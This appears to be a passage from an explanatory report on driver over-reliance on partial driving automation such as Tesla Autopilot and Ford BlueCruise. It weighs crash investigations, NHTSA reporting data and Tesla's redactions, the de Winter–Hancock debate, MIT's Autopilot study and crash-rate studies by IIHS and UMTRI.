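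Evidence about how drivers respond to instructions supports the regulators. The NTSB cites a 2025 field study of a system that requires hands on the wheel, in which drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph. Some may have been holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor, but the instruction still did not produce the behaviour the manufacturer expected. A manual is even less useful when it omits an important limit, as Ford's did with the 65 mph cut-off for stationary vehicles.

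But foreseeability alone is too broad a test. People have been drinking, speeding and ignoring instructions for as long as there have been cars, so nearly all bad driving is foreseeable. Another useful question is whether the manufacturer could have prevented the misuse at reasonable cost, ideally with equipment already in the car.

| Misuse | What the car could use to detect it | Possible safeguard |
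|---|---|---|
| Automation on an unsuitable road | Satellite positioning and maps | Refuse to switch on there |
| Driving far above the limit | Camera that reads speed-limit signs | Cap the speed while the automation is on |
| Phone held above the wheel | Driver-facing camera, but not as Ford had set it up | Detect phones in that position |
| Driving drunk | Nothing designed for the purpose | Alcohol sensors or more capable cameras |

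By this test, the case against the manufacturers is strongest on wrong roads and speeding. Tesla's cars evidently had some information about road type by spring 2019, because the one at Key Largo limited its speed under Autopilot on an undivided road. Ford's car could read speed-limit signs, but BlueCruise did not have to keep to the posted limit.

The phone is a harder case. To earn Euro NCAP's top ratings, cars must now detect a phone held high on the wheel, so the problem is solvable. But Ford designed its camera before that standard applied, and a driver can always look for another position the camera misses.

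Alcohol is the hardest of these misuses for a single company to deal with. In 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require technology against impaired driving in all new passenger cars, with a final rule due by November 2024. NHTSA missed the deadline. When the NTSB published its report in March 2026, NHTSA expected to finish analysing public comments in November 2026 and had given no date for a rule.

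A safeguard also has to stay on to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened the agency's query into Tesla's update, lists 20 crashes that happened after the update. Tesla had told the agency that owners must opt in to part of the remedy and can easily reverse it. Drivers who intend to misuse the system are probably the least likely to opt in.

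## What crash files can and cannot prove about the predictions

The 20 crashes that NHTSA listed after Tesla's recall prove that the update did not prevent every crash. They cannot show how many it did prevent, because there are no files on crashes that didn't happen. The same gap affects every prediction about drivers, since crash files omit the driver who read her messages for ten miles without encountering a hazard and the one who looked up in time to brake.

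### Why inattention fills the files

Suppose drivers in a fleet are inattentive 10% of the time. When they meet a hazard that the car does not handle, inattentive drivers crash in 1 case out of 20 and attentive drivers in 1 out of 1,000.

Out of 10,000 such hazards, inattentive drivers meet 1,000 and crash 50 times, while attentive drivers meet 9,000 and crash 9 times. An investigator reviewing all 59 crash files would find inattention in 50 of them, or 85%. Yet drivers are attentive 90% of the time, and inattentive drivers avoid crashing in 95% of the hazards they meet.

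NHTSA found that drivers braked late or not at all in 82% of the Tesla crashes it could check. That result would be consistent with this fleet, but also with very different ones.

| Invented figures, per 10,000 hazards | Rarely inattentive | Sometimes inattentive | Often inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time inattentive | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of a crash when inattentive | 1 in 4 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 60 |
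| Crashes with an inattentive driver | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Crashes with an attentive driver | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Share of crashes involving inattention | 84% | 85% | 88% |

The three sets of files would look almost the same, even though drivers in the last fleet are inattentive 15 times as often as those in the first. To tell the fleets apart, researchers have to measure attention on drives that end safely, as the field studies with borrowed cars did. If drivers are distracted 30% of the time, as the last group of Volvo drivers were, and 85% of crashes involve distraction, then a distracted driver is about 13 times as likely to crash at a given hazard as an attentive one.

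Even that figure would measure only how dangerous inattention is. Over-reliance means that people watch the road less carefully when the car steers than when they steer themselves, so testing for it requires the same numbers for manual driving.

A single crash file can still refute a claim that something never happens. The Williston crash showed that a sober adult could let a car drive under a lorry in clear daylight. The files are good evidence that such over-reliance occurs outside the laboratory, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

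### A verdict that borrows from the laboratory

The NTSB used ideas from laboratory research to reach its findings of over-reliance, so those findings are not independent support for that research. In the San Antonio crash, the agency had evidence of very short looks at the road, two earlier alerts and signs that the driver understood BlueCruise. From this, it inferred that over-reliance and complacency had caused his disengagement. The same evidence would also fit a driver who did not particularly trust his car but badly wanted to find a charging station.

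The NTSB uses a definition of over-reliance from Parasuraman and Riley that covers any driver who looks away for too long with the automation on, whatever her reasons. "Inattention due to over-reliance" therefore comes close to describing the same behaviour twice. The phrase explains the inattention only if it means that the driver would have kept watching if she had been steering, and recorder data cannot show whether she would have.

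Later reports also rely on earlier findings. The 2026 report cites the agency's own findings from Culver City, Delray Beach and Mountain View as evidence that drivers find it hard to monitor automation. The Williston report had already cited Parasuraman's experiments. The six findings of over-reliance since 2016 are therefore not six independent confirmations of the predictions.

A finding of over-reliance might add little support for the laboratory's account, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose investigators would find over-reliance in 95% of these crashes if the account were right and in 90% if it were wrong, because a driver who fails to react looks much the same either way. One such finding would then raise the odds that the account is right by about 6%, and six would raise them by 38%, even if each were independent of the others.

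The circularity matters only to someone who wants to use the NTSB's verdicts to test a theory. It is not much of a criticism of the NTSB, whose job is to prevent future crashes. A better driver monitor would help whether the driver trusts the car too much or is simply absorbed in a map.

### Facts that stand without the verdict

Much of what investigators record does not depend on any theory of trust.

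| Fact | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No braking or steering before impact | The driver did not respond | Whether she saw the hazard |
| Direction of gaze | Roughly where her eyes pointed | What she noticed, and whether a phone was in the way |
| Time the hazard was in view | How long an attentive driver could have had | Whether another vehicle blocked the view |
| Earlier attention alerts | She had failed the car's test of attention | Why she failed it |
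| State of the automation | Whether the car was steering | Whether she would have looked away without it |

In the San Antonio crash, the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds, the driver looked at his console three times in the last five seconds, and nobody braked. These facts don't depend on Parasuraman's experiments, so they can test predictions about behaviour, such as the prediction that drivers will look at other things when their cars steer for them.

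Estimates of how long a hazard was in view need the most care. Investigators calculate them from the shape of the road and the speed of the car, but traffic can hide a hazard, as it may have done in Philadelphia.

The evidence also varies by manufacturer. Ford's cars recorded where drivers were looking in the last five seconds before the crash, whereas NHTSA reported only what the 11 Tesla drivers who hit emergency vehicles did with their hands.

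### Which crashes reach the regulator

NHTSA's 2021 standing order requires companies to report Level 2 crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was involved. The order should have given a fuller picture than a few detailed investigations can, but a company can report only the crashes it hears about.

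By the NTSB's count, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the total. The next highest carmaker reported 99, Ford reported 35, and nine companies reported fewer than ten each.

Tesla's cars send data to the company over the mobile network, which is how it learned of 83% of the incidents it reported. Ford's data programmes do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed. At least 92% of the incidents Ford screens come from its insurance service, and most turn out not to involve BlueCruise. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum post. It learned of the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, after about a month, because NTSB investigators asked for details. Without that request, the crash might have stayed out of the database.

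Tesla also misses some crashes, because a car cannot send data if it has no reception or if the impact breaks its antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no data from the car. Tesla's data also over-represent crashes in which airbags deploy, which probably makes late braking look more important than mode confusion.

The gap between 2,439 and 35 is therefore weak evidence of which system is safer. Tesla's drivers may cover far more miles with the automation on. But other manufacturers have also sold many cars with Level 2 systems. Among 2023 models from nine large carmakers other than Tesla, 54% could keep themselves centred in a lane. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not include all of these crashes. NHTSA did not rely on a simple comparison of counts when it judged Autopilot.

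### What outsiders cannot read

Tesla also redacts more of what it reports. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), virtually all of the company's reports omit the crash description, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, which Tesla calls confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Lambert puts Tesla's total at nearly 4,000 crashes by September 2026. Eight more months of driving explain some of the difference from the NTSB's count, and Lambert and the NTSB may also have counted revised reports differently.

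NHTSA used Tesla's descriptions in its own review, so it can read at least some of what the public cannot. The redactions mainly affect outside researchers, who would need the entry that Tesla withholds to find out how often drivers crash on roads a system was not designed for.

Journalists have tried to find the missing details by matching the place, time and type of car in the filings with local news. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes one match, a crash in Vineland, New Jersey, on 22 August 2026. A Tesla Model Y ran off the left side of the road, crossed the grass, hit a tree and struck an oncoming car, killing its driver. The police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and no news report mentioned automation, but Tesla's filing lists the system as "Verified Engaged".

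That entry does not establish that the car was steering itself when it left the road, because the order covers any use of the system in the 30 seconds before a crash. The driver might have overridden the steering by accident, taken over deliberately and lost control, or done nothing. The description of the crash might show which of these happened, but Tesla redacted the details.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas with driver assistance on were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted why the cars had stopped in these cases too. A crash would be evidence about driver disengagement if the car stopped because its driver had ignored every alert, but about sensors if it stopped for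 an obstacle that was not there.

These matches suggest that police records undercount crashes with automation on, perhaps badly. They don't show how often over-reliance contributed to those crashes.

### The charge of exaggeration

Some researchers think their own field has overstated the danger. Joost de Winter, who had worked on several of the driving studies described earlier, wrote a short commentary in response to *Some pitfalls in the promises of automated and autonomous vehicles*, a 2019 paper in which the human-factors researcher Peter Hancock called people "magnificently disqualified" for supervising automation. De Winter thought the usual account of automation's pitfalls might be exaggerated, and admitted that he had given this account himself.

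One of his arguments is that drivers are inattentive in ordinary cars too. A driver steering by hand who does not see a stationary obstacle will hit it, but with automation on, she will hit it only if the car fails at the same moment.

Suppose a driver misses 10 of every 1,000 hazards when she drives by hand, and crashes 10 times. With automation she misses 30, but the car deals with 27 of them, so she crashes 3 times. Investigators would open three files, each with an inattentive driver and the automation on. They would have no file on the seven crashes the automation prevented, and could easily conclude that automation was making drivers less safe.

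These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how often the car catches what the driver misses. The Ford's cruise control ignores stopped cars at motorway speed, so in that case the rate may be close to zero. The comparison also favours partial automation. Many new cars have automatic emergency braking, which can brake for an inattentive driver even when she is steering, so only the additional benefit of partial automation should be counted.

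De Winter's other main argument is about the vigilance experiments. He pointed out that Mackworth's clock was hard to watch by design, since even a blink could hide the signal. In a 1963 experiment he cites, people listened for brief increases in the loudness of a steady hiss. They missed about 70% of the 0.6-decibel increases but only about 1% of the 2.1-decibel ones. He also cited a military study in which operators spotted targets sooner when the vehicle drove itself, although he accepted that ordinary drivers have less training and motivation.

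This agrees with Scanlon's later results and is a good reason not to predict crashes from Mackworth's results alone. But it does not explain the result of Victor's experiment, in which some drivers were looking at the obstacle when they hit it.

Hancock replied that the commentators mostly agreed with him, despite differences over details. He thought the harder problem was getting the field's knowledge to people outside it. He had sent the whole exchange to Elon Musk and received no answer.

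De Winter and Hancock did not disagree much. De Winter had written that there was too little data to say whether Autopilot was safer than manual driving, and two years later he and Hancock co-wrote *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* (2021). In a further debate, *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) listed misuse among six pitfalls of automation. De Winter accepted that the pitfalls exist but objected to how much weight researchers gave them. If he is right, over-reliance does cause some crashes, but few compared with the number that automation prevents.

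### Drivers who responded every time

The most striking evidence for the sceptics comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), in which Lex Fridman and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied recordings of people driving Teslas in ordinary traffic. Among 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, they found 8,729 "tricky situations". Reviewers judged that the driver had responded in time in every one.

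In *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, Rei reports that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of the situations and reacted quickly in 4.5%. The cars covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them (about 112,500) on Autopilot.

Edward Niedermeyer criticised MIT's study of Autopilot users in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*, but acknowledged that his past disputes with Fridman, one of its researchers, had affected his view of it. Some participants drove MIT's cars, after a check of their driving and criminal records and more training than most buyers get. Others were Tesla owners who volunteered, some through online forums for enthusiasts, and may have wanted the system to look good. The data contained no crashes. Fridman and his colleagues warned that safety problems might develop over longer periods, and suggested that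 Autopilot's imperfections might have helped to keep drivers alert.

Niedermeyer also quotes Musk as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. This is an informal remark, not data, but Musk has every reason to prefer Fridman's result.

The sample also leaves out many drivers who did not respond at all, because the researchers looked for tricky situations where Autopilot had disengaged, which usually means that the driver had decided to act. If a driver overlooked a hazard and the car dealt with it, or the hazard went away, Autopilot stayed on and the moment was not sampled. Crash files, by contrast, leave out the drivers who responded in time.

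The perfect score also doesn't rule out rare failures. If drivers responded too late in 1 tricky situation out of 10,000, a study of this size would still have about a 42% chance of finding no such case. Tricky situations came up roughly every 13 miles on Autopilot, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 7,800 late responses per billion Autopilot miles across a large fleet. Fridman's result is good evidence against the idea that most drivers stop responding to Autopilot's everyday difficulties, but it is compatible with thousands of dangerous lapses across a fleet.

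NHTSA's own field study, with 120 drivers in borrowed cars, has a similar limit. NHTSA recorded 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, and found no statistical relationship between their rate and the use of automation. A third of the miles were automated, so if automation made no difference, about 24 of these 71 events would have happened with it on. Chance alone could easily shift that number by five in either direction, so the study could have missed a moderate increase in risk, though it would probably have detected a threefold one.

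### Comparing crash rates

A crash rate includes safe miles as well as crashes, so it avoids the selection problem. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) used police reports from 17 states and odometer readings to compare cars of the same make with and without partial automation. The cars were 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs. Both groups in each comparison had the relevant crash-avoidance systems, so any difference should reflect what partial automation added.

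She analysed the motorway crashes that these systems might prevent, then repeated the analysis on other roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the systems. In the table, 1.00 means no difference, and 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile in cars with partial automation. The brackets give the range of plausible values.

| Crash type | Motorways | Roads at 35 mph or less |
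|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the car ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Nissans with partial automation did better on motorways than those without it, but their advantage was even larger on slow roads, where drivers would hardly have used the system. Something else, such as better headlights or more careful buyers, must therefore explain at least part of the difference. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond what emergency braking and lane-keeping systems already do.

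Other comparisons had similar results. In *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*, Cicchino, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022) found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. Insurance claims showed no extra benefit from the Nissan or BMW systems either, although IIHS points out that claims data do not record the type of road or whether the automation was on.

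Cicchino did not know whether drivers had the automation on when they crashed, so her result is hard to use as a test of over-reliance. In a study she cites, people with Volvo's system used it for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If the BMW owners used theirs for 20%, and the system prevented every lane-departure crash while it was on, the overall figure would fall only from 1 to 0.80. If the system instead raised the risk by 85% while it was on, the figure would rise to 1.17. Both figures are within the range for BMW, so the data are consistent with either effect.

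Even an exact figure of 1.00 would not mean that over-reliance was harmless. Automation might prevent 100 crashes by keeping tired drivers in their lanes and cause another 100 by letting alert drivers read their phones, which would leave the crash rate unchanged. Cicchino's result therefore gives no estimate of how many crashes over-reliance causes. It is mainly evidence against the claim that partial automation has already been shown to improve safety, and so against the assumption that its benefits outweigh its harm.

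The systems she studied were also early ones that required hands on the wheel. A newer and much larger study does not fill that gap. The University of Michigan's transport research institute, UMTRI (2026), worked with General Motors to match about 12 million of the company's cars with more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. The researchers used crashes that the equipment should not affect, such as being hit from behind, to estimate how much the cars were on the road. For example, if cars with and without emergency braking were each hit from behind 1,000 times, but the cars with it hit the car ahead 430 times and the cars without it did so 1,000 times, the researchers would estimate that emergency braking cut those crashes by 57%.

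That is the reduction UMTRI found in rear-end crashes with injuries. Lane-keeping assistance led to 14% fewer injury crashes in which a single car left the road. UMTRI gave no result for partial automation. Its method could compare cars with and without such a system, but finding the effect of using it would require knowing when it was on, and the Vineland case suggests that police often do not know.

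*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the most recent crash-rate study from IIHS, covers cars that drive without supervision. Teoh and colleagues note that differences in crash-reporting rules make even these cars difficult to compare with human drivers.

The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer automatically of any crash that the standing order covers. This would give a more complete count of crashes. Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven with the automation on, by type of road, and researchers still depend on manufacturers choosing to release that data.
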